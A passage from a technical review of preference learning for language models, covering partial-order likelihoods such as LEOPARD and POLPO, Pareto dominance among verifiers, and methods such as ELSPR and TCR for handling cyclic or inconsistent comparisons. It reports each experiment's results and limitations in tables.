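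The researchers also trained the model to answer questions from several retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer. Average accuracy rose from 40.96% to 46.92% with five documents and from 38.84% to 41.42% with ten. But when the answer was in the first of ten documents, accuracy fell from 46.41% to 35.72%. The researchers compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so this experiment does not show whether a partial order is better than a complete one.

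### Building an order from choices

Partial orders can also combine different kinds of feedback in one loss. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) does this with LEOPARD, a method for training agents in simulated environments. LEOPARD learns a reward model from pairwise preferences and from demonstrations of good and bad behaviour. It ranks good demonstrations above all the agent's own attempts and bad ones below them. A teacher can also rank the demonstrations within each group.

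LEOPARD treats each item as a choice from a set that contains the item and everything below it:

P(i) = e^(r(i)) / [ e^(r(i)) + Σ_{j below i} e^(r(j)) ].

The likelihood of the order is the product of these probabilities, so computing it takes only one softmax per item and no sum over rankings. For a complete ranking, the likelihood is exactly the Plackett-Luce probability, and for a single best choice, it is the usual softmax. The full formula also multiplies the rewards by a constant for each kind of feedback that reflects how reliable it is.

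For A and B both above C, however, the formula gives 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 instead of 8/15, because it treats the two choices as independent. In the experiments, this error affects only the bad demonstrations. The good ones had a complete ranking, for which the formula is exact, but many of the agent's attempts were placed above the same bad demonstration without being ranked against each other.

Each pairwise preference forms an order of its own, so contradictory preferences, including cycles, raise the loss without making it infinite. Brown and colleagues prove that if the total loss is below log 2, the learned rewards agree with every recorded comparison. This condition is hard to meet with noisy feedback. With 256 preferences, for example, the average loss per preference would have to be below 0.003.

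The researchers tested LEOPARD on four control tasks, with feedback that a program generated from the true reward. They compared it with two other ways of using both preferences and good demonstrations. One learns from the demonstrations first, with a method called DeepIRL, and then from the preferences. The other, AILP, combines preferences with adversarial imitation learning. The table shows the average final reward over 16 runs, using the best setting of each baseline for each task:

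| Task | LEOPARD | DeepIRL, then preferences | AILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 1,540 | 25 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 | −172 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 | −684 |
| Ant | 2,630 | −766 | 150 |

The Cliff Walking figures leave out runs with extremely low rewards, including 2 of LEOPARD's 16.

The gaps are large, but the partial order is only one of several differences between the methods. LEOPARD also used the rankings of the demonstrations, which the baselines could not use, and trained its reward model until the loss had roughly converged. No experiment compared LEOPARD's formula with the exact likelihood.

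Bad demonstrations had mixed effects. In training without preferences, replacing half of the good demonstrations with bad ones lowered the final reward from 5,020 to 2,870 on Half Cheetah and from 3,000 to 754 on Ant, but raised it from 580 to 883 on Cliff Walking. The rule that good demonstrations outrank everything the agent does becomes wrong once the agent performs as well as the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues say their method could easily be applied to language models, but they did not test this.

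### Orders from several verifiers

POLPO, the method of Yamashita and colleagues, takes its partial order from verifiers, programs that check whether a response meets a requirement. Each verifier might run one test on code, or check other writing for its format or a required word. POLPO trains the policy directly on the verifiers' results, with no human comparisons or reward model, so it provides only indirect evidence about learning from human feedback.

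The order comes from Pareto dominance. One response dominates another if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. The paper gives an example with three programs:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| y2 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| y3 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Here y1 dominates y3, while y2 is incomparable with both because it alone passes the third test. A reward for passing every test would give all three programs zero. A reward for the share of tests passed would rank y1 above y2 and tie y2 with y3, although nobody has said that the first two tests together matter more than the third.

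POLPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, finds every pair in which one response dominates the other, and minimizes the negative log-probability of the resulting partial order. It uses DPO's implicit rewards, so the loss trains the policy directly. If one response beats two others and all three have equal implicit rewards, the loss pushes the winner's implicit reward up with a strength of 2/3 and each loser's down with a strength of 1/3. Computing the exact likelihood added less than 0.1% to training time in the coding experiments.

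The researchers first tested POLPO on FizzBuzz, a standard programming exercise in which a program prints "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another, and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. A very small policy filled in three blanks in a fixed program, and 60 verifiers each checked one input. After about 100,000 sampled programs, the policy wrote a correct one 90% of the time, and it reached that level in all 15 runs.

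The baseline was GRPO, a common method that makes responses more likely if their reward is above their group's average. GRPO never reached 90% within 512,000 programs when the reward was for passing every check, but it did in 7 of 15 runs when the reward was the share of checks passed. When the two numbers were 3 and 11, only one of the 60 inputs, 33, was a multiple of both. After 153,600 programs, the GRPO policy trained on the share of checks passed was passing 98% of checks on average but got 33 right only 0.03% of the time, compared with 99% for POLPO's policy.

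The FizzBuzz experiment also provides evidence that Pareto dominance itself helps. A variant called POLPO-Rate used the same likelihood but ordered programs by the number of checks passed. It needed more programs than POLPO for two of the three pairs of numbers, and for the third it failed to reach 90% in two of five runs.

### The order or the likelihood?

The researchers then trained language models on two sets of programming problems, MBPP and APPS, and on two sets of prompts with several constraints, IFM5 and MulDimIF. The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which the response passed every check:

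| Training method | MBPP, 0.6B model | MBPP, 4B model | APPS | IFM5 | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.00 | 62.40 | 20.50 | 27.1 | 57.3 |
| GRPO, all checks | 41.47 | 66.53 | 23.60 | 56.4 | 88.3 |
| GRPO, pass rate | 42.47 | 66.60 | 23.30 | 57.1 | 89.1 |
| Pareto order, split into pairs | 39.73 | 66.27 | 21.70 | 61.0 | 89.0 |
| Pareto order, one choice per response | 41.27 | 65.87 | 21.80 | 59.6 | 89.7 |
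| Pareto order, exact likelihood (POLPO) | 44.73 | 67.93 | 25.90 | 61.3 | 90.1 |

The "one choice per response" method is GraphDPO, which applies essentially the same formula as LEOPARD to the policy's implicit rewards. The last three rows therefore show the effect of changing only the loss while keeping the order the same.

POLPO has the highest score in every column, but the reason seems to vary between tasks. On the programming problems, both simpler losses did worse than GRPO with the pass rate, so the Pareto order helped only in combination with the exact likelihood. On IFM5, splitting the order into pairs gained 3.9 points over GRPO with the pass rate and POLPO gained 4.2, so the exact likelihood added only 0.3 points. The APPS figures come from a single training run per method, and the others are averages of three.

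Pareto dominance also had little chance to affect the results on MBPP, where each problem has only three tests. POLPO-Rate scored 42.00 with the 0.6B model and 67.40 with the 4B model, 2.7 and 0.5 points below POLPO. But at most about 7% of the smaller model's groups, and 2% of the larger model's, had both a dominated response and a pair that passed different tests without either dominating the other. In nearly all the other groups, the two rules give the same comparisons. With three runs each, the 2.7-point gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it could be due to chance.

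### The cost of abstaining

Each additional criterion gives two responses another way to be incomparable. Suppose that a response passes each check half the time, independently of the others. With K checks, the chance that one of two responses dominates the other is

2 · [ (3/4)^K − (1/2)^K ].

| Checks | Pairs with an order | Average number in a group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14 |
| 3 | 59% | 17 |
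| 5 | 41% | 12 |
| 10 | 11% | 3 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 0.2 |

A few checks are better than one because they separate responses that would otherwise be equal. But with 20 checks, most groups of eight responses would contain no ordered pair, so their loss would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from them.

Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but it rarely arose in their experiments. In at most about 1.3% of groups, the responses had different results but none dominated another. Real checks are far from independent, since a program that crashes fails every test and a correct one passes them all.

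Much more often, a group provided no signal because all its responses had identical results. After training on IFM5, this was true of 84.7% of POLPO's groups. In 56.5% of groups, every response passed every check, which leaves about 28% in which they all failed the same checks. A pass-rate reward would also give no signal in groups with identical results.

Abstaining somewhat reduced the training signal late in training. Among the final IFM5 groups that still had a failed check, 32.1% gave POLPO a signal, compared with 41.5% for GRPO with the pass rate. These groups came from different policies, so the difference is not due to the rule alone.

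The problem could be worse with human ratings, which have finer scales and may conflict more often. If ratings on the four criteria were independent and never tied, only one pair of responses in eight would be ordered. In the earlier UltraFeedback example about the Mississippi Arts Center, response C has the highest total, but no response dominates another. C matches or beats A on three criteria, but the pair is unordered because C is one point behind on honesty.

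Pareto dominance also gives every criterion the same power to block a comparison. On MathIF, a set of mathematics problems with added writing constraints, a correct answer that breaks one constraint is incomparable with a wrong answer that obeys them all. With the model's separate thinking stage switched off, POLPO's policy obeyed every constraint on 81.4% of problems, compared with 55.7% for GRPO with the all-checks reward. But it solved fewer problems correctly, 26.9% compared with 31.4%. It did both on 21.4% of problems, compared with 20.2% for GRPO, a difference of 5 problems out of 420. GRPO with the pass rate as its reward solved 27.1% correctly, so the loss of accuracy may come from rewarding partial success in general.

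POLPO's likelihood works with any rule that produces a partial order. For example, a developer could rank every correct answer above every wrong one, and use Pareto dominance only between answers that are both correct or both wrong. This would leave fewer pairs unordered, but the developer would have to decide which criterion comes first.

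## Turning cyclic comparisons into partial rankings

The likelihood for partial orders cannot handle cycles. A developer who does not want to model cycles with preference embeddings can leave the responses in a cycle unordered and keep the comparisons that do not conflict.

### Grouping responses that reach each other

Comparisons can be represented as a graph, with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. Two responses belong to the same group, called a strongly connected component, if each can be reached from the other by following arrows. A response that is in no cycle forms a group of its own. All the arrows between two groups point the same way, because arrows in both directions would merge the groups. The groups cannot form a cycle for the same reason. If every pair of responses has a winner, the groups therefore have a single order.

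Suppose A beats four other responses, E loses to all the others, and B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. The partial ranking puts A first and E last, with B, C and D in one group between them. The developer drops the three comparisons in the cycle and keeps the other seven. Six complete rankings agree with this partial ranking, one for each order of B, C and D, and the likelihood from the previous section is the sum of their probabilities.

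Keeping the cycle or recording three ties would pull the rewards of B, C and D together. Dropping the cycle removes this pull, so the reward model can put B far above D.

The method is also fragile. If E beats A and the other nine comparisons stay the same, the arrows lead from A to B, from B to E, and from E back to A. All five responses then fall into one group, and none is ranked above another.

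The damage from a single error depends on how far apart the two responses are. The table starts from five responses in a strict ranking and reverses one comparison:

| Distance between the two responses | Size of the group | Comparisons kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | No group | 10, including the error |
| 2 places | 3 | 7 |
| 3 places | 4 | 4 |
| 4 places | 5 | 0 |

If an annotator mistakenly reverses the comparison between two responses that are adjacent in the ranking, they swap places and no cycle forms. Annotators probably make most of their mistakes on responses of similar quality, and these mistakes are the hardest to detect by looking for cycles.

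### How ELSPR filters a judge's verdicts

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues start from the same groups but rank the responses in each by number of wins, treating equal numbers as ties. They then discard every comparison that disagrees with the ranking. In the first example, B, C and D tie with two wins each, so the same seven comparisons remain. If E beats A, the group of five has three wins for A, two each for B, C and D, and one for E, so six comparisons remain instead of none.

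The researchers used responses from 21 language models to the questions in AlpacaEval, 14 models for training data and 7 for testing. Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, compared the responses to each question in pairs, in both orders. If its two verdicts conflicted, the researchers drew arrows both ways, which represents a tie. The filter removed about 20% of the verdicts. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge on either the full or the filtered data, separately for each of AlpacaEval's five question sets. The figures for the trained judges are averages over these sets:

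| Judge | Responses in an intransitive group | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | 67.96% | 68.9% |
| Small model, all verdicts | 64.28% | 66.5% |
| Small model, filtered verdicts | 50.50% | 67.1% |

Removing 20% of the verdicts at random had almost no effect on intransitivity, so the improvement depends on which verdicts the filter removes. The filter also worked on a Llama model, where the average fell from 60.6% to 48.1%.

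These rates aren't directly comparable with the cycle rates of under 3% that Xu and colleagues found for GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, because *ELSPR* counts the responses that belong to an intransitive group. With seven responses per question, one upset between the best and the worst can put all seven in a group. Verdicts that change with the order of presentation can also create groups. If a judge has a single ranking of seven responses, but its verdicts on neighbours in that ranking change with the order of presentation, two-way arrows connect each response to the next. All seven then form one group, and the judge's rate is 100%. Some of the fall from 64% to 50% may therefore come from less position bias rather than fewer cycles.

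The gain in agreement with people is only 0.6 points on about 650 questions, which could easily be chance. The filtered data made the judge more consistent but not clearly more accurate. It also reduced intransitivity less when the prompt allowed the judge to declare ties. On the question sets each judge had trained on, the average intransitivity rate fell from 78.5% to 75.1%, and on one of the five sets it rose.

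### Asking the judge to rank again

In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) looked for unreliable feedback by having GPT-4 rank the same seven responses to a prompt five times, with the responses reshuffled each time. He called this method Repeated Ranking. Only 8.4% of the top responses came first in all five rankings. Devine measured agreement between the five rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when they are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. He then trained an 8B multilingual model on the best and worst response to each prompt, using either all 2,714 prompts or only those with the most consistent rankings.

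| Prompts used | MT-Bench, six languages | Belebele, twelve languages |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.42 | 66.4 |
| All | 7.71 | 53.5 |
| Most consistent 75% | 7.78 | 66.2 |
| Most consistent 50% | 7.91 | 60.2 |
| Most consistent 25% | 7.84 | 66.9 |

In every language, training on the most consistent half of the prompts gave higher MT-Bench scores than training on a random half, so the gain does not come from using less data. The gain is small, though, and more than half of it comes from Russian, where the score rose from 8.30 to 8.94. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, scores go up and down as the share of prompts falls, which suggests they vary a lot between training runs. GPT-4 ranked the training responses and GPT-4-Turbo graded the MT-Bench answers, so the MT-Bench scores may partly measure agreement with GPT-4's rankings.

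Devine's Repeated Ranking, like any method that collects ranked lists, cannot detect a cycle. *ELSPR*, by Yu and colleagues, can detect one, but it collects only one verdict per order of presentation, so it cannot distinguish a one-off error from a stable preference. Repeated Ranking discards whole prompts, mostly ones where the responses are probably hard to tell apart, while *ELSPR* discards individual verdicts.

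### Finding the closest set of tiers

Sorting items into tiers is an old problem. A bucket order is a ranking of tiers, and *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (2025) describes how to write one as a table. The entry for a pair of responses is 1 if the first is in a higher tier, 0.5 if both are in the same tier, and 0 if the first is in a lower tier. The optimal bucket order problem is to find the bucket order whose table has the smallest total absolute difference from the observed win rates. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026) mentions variants in which the developer fixes the number of tiers in advance.

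In a balanced cycle of three, let p be the win rate on each link. Each pair appears twice in the table, once from each side, so the distances are

one tier for all three: 6p − 3,

a complete ranking: 4 − 2p.

The single tier is closer than a ranking when p is below 7/8. At p = 80%, its distance is 1.8, compared with 2.4 for a ranking, so the method ties the three responses. The cycle is clearest when annotators are unanimous, but the single tier's distance is then 3, compared with 2 for a ranking, so the method ranks the responses. Three rankings are equally close, each breaking the cycle at a different link, so the choice among them is arbitrary.

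Wang, Alfaro and Bengs (2025), in *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking*, note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In their tests, simpler scores often worked better than the leading approximation when the rankings in the data were incomplete. One of these was the average win rate, with items tied when their scores were close. They describe the items in a tier as "tied or incomparable", so a bucket order, like an annotation form with one middle option, doesn't distinguish ties from incomparability.

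If the result has to be a complete ranking, the corresponding target is the Kemeny ranking, which contradicts as few comparisons as possible. Two methods for language-model judges use a fast approximation to find such a ranking and then delete the comparisons that contradict it. One is Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*. The other is GED, from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, which first merges the verdicts of several judges. In the example with five responses, the rules keep different numbers of comparisons:

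| Rule | B, C and D form a cycle | E also beats A |
|---|---|---|
| Leave each group unordered | 7 | 0 |
| ELSPR | 7 | 6 |
| Delete as few as possible | 9 | 8 |

Deleting only one comparison from the cycle ranks B, C and D, although the data give no basis for ranking any one of them above the other two. Which one comes first depends on how the algorithm breaks ties.

### Are the deleted comparisons errors?

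All these filters help if cycles are noise, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that they mostly are. They found cycles in 5% to 9% of sets of four responses, depending on the judge. They also simulated judges who made random errors when comparing 8 to 12 responses that had a true ranking. About 85% of the comparisons that TCR deleted were errors, compared with 20% of all comparisons. The simulation shows that TCR finds random errors when a true ranking exists, but whether one exists is disputed. The theorem that supports GED also assumes a true order without cycles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TCR could delete valid preferences when responses excel on different criteria.

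The best evidence for the noise explanation comes from tasks with right answers. Hu and colleagues had three small models compare ten answers to each question, then measured how good the top-ranked answer was. Deleting the cycles raised the score from 69.25 to 70.73 on programming problems and from 74.29 to 75.58 on a set of mathematics problems. It also raised the average score over five benchmarks by between 0.9 and 2 points for each of four judges working alone. A wrong program cannot be better than a correct one by these scores, so a judge that prefers the wrong one has made an error.

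The results are less clear on open-ended tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues used TCR to train Qwen3-14B, with these scores on Arena-Hard over five runs:

| Reward | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Win rate, nothing deleted | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Random deletions | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| HodgeRank, nothing deleted | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

TCR leads the win rate by 1.3 points, about twice the standard error of that difference. But it leads HodgeRank, which fits rewards to all the comparisons by least squares, by only 0.4 points. If every pair has a winner and each verdict counts as plus or minus 1, HodgeRank's rewards are the row averages from the game models, which increase linearly with the win rate. Training rescales the rewards within each group of responses, so HodgeRank and the win rate would then give the policy the same signal. Ties may explain some of the 0.9-point gap between the two methods,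 but much of that gap, and much of TCR's lead, could be noise.

A judge that produces fewer cycles is also not necessarily more accurate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried four prompts for the judge that supplied their training data. The prompt with the fewest cycles (2.3%) had the lowest accuracy (76.8%), and the one with the most cycles (6.7%) had the highest (85.7%). They explain that cautious prompts produce more ties, which leave fewer arrows to form a cycle.

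Chawla and colleagues found that random error around a single scale could not explain the choices of any model they tested, which is evidence against treating every cycle as noise. *ELSPR* also gives an example of a cycle that is not an error. Response A is the most rigorous and the least rich in content, B is the richest and the least vivid, and C is the most vivid and the least rigorous. Each ranks second on its remaining quality. If a judge prefers whichever response is better on two of the three qualities, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. All three verdicts apply the same rule correctly, but the filter discards them. It would also discard the cycles built from UltraFeedback, which the models in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* could learn. *Back to Blackwell* keeps such verdicts and changes the training target instead.

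Grouping preserves some of the information a policy needs even when the cycles are real. If a majority prefers one response in every pair, a von Neumann winner puts weight only on responses in the top group, which social choice theorists call the Smith set. However, the weights within that group depend on the margins. In the earlier lopsided cycle, with links of 90%, 60% and 60%, the equilibrium gives two-thirds of the weight to C. Grouping discards the comparisons within the group that show this, and counting majority wins leaves all three responses tied.

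Filtering first also makes it harder to find out later whether the cycles were real. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that finds inconsistent regions of a very large preference dataset and concentrates new labelling there. The pipeline keeps an original label only if it matches the preference of a reference reward model and that of either another reward model or a set of language-model judges. The paper suggests that the same data could train models that allow cycles. But a scalar reward model can match at most two of the three preferences in a three-way cycle, so this rule would break every such cycle in the original labels before a model that allows cycles is trained on them.

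A more direct test would have people judge the deleted comparisons again without seeing the first verdict. If the deleted verdicts were random errors, most of the new verdicts would go the other way. If people kept reproducing the deleted verdicts, the filter would be removing real preferences, and separate labels for each annotator and criterion could show which annotators and criteria those preferences came from.
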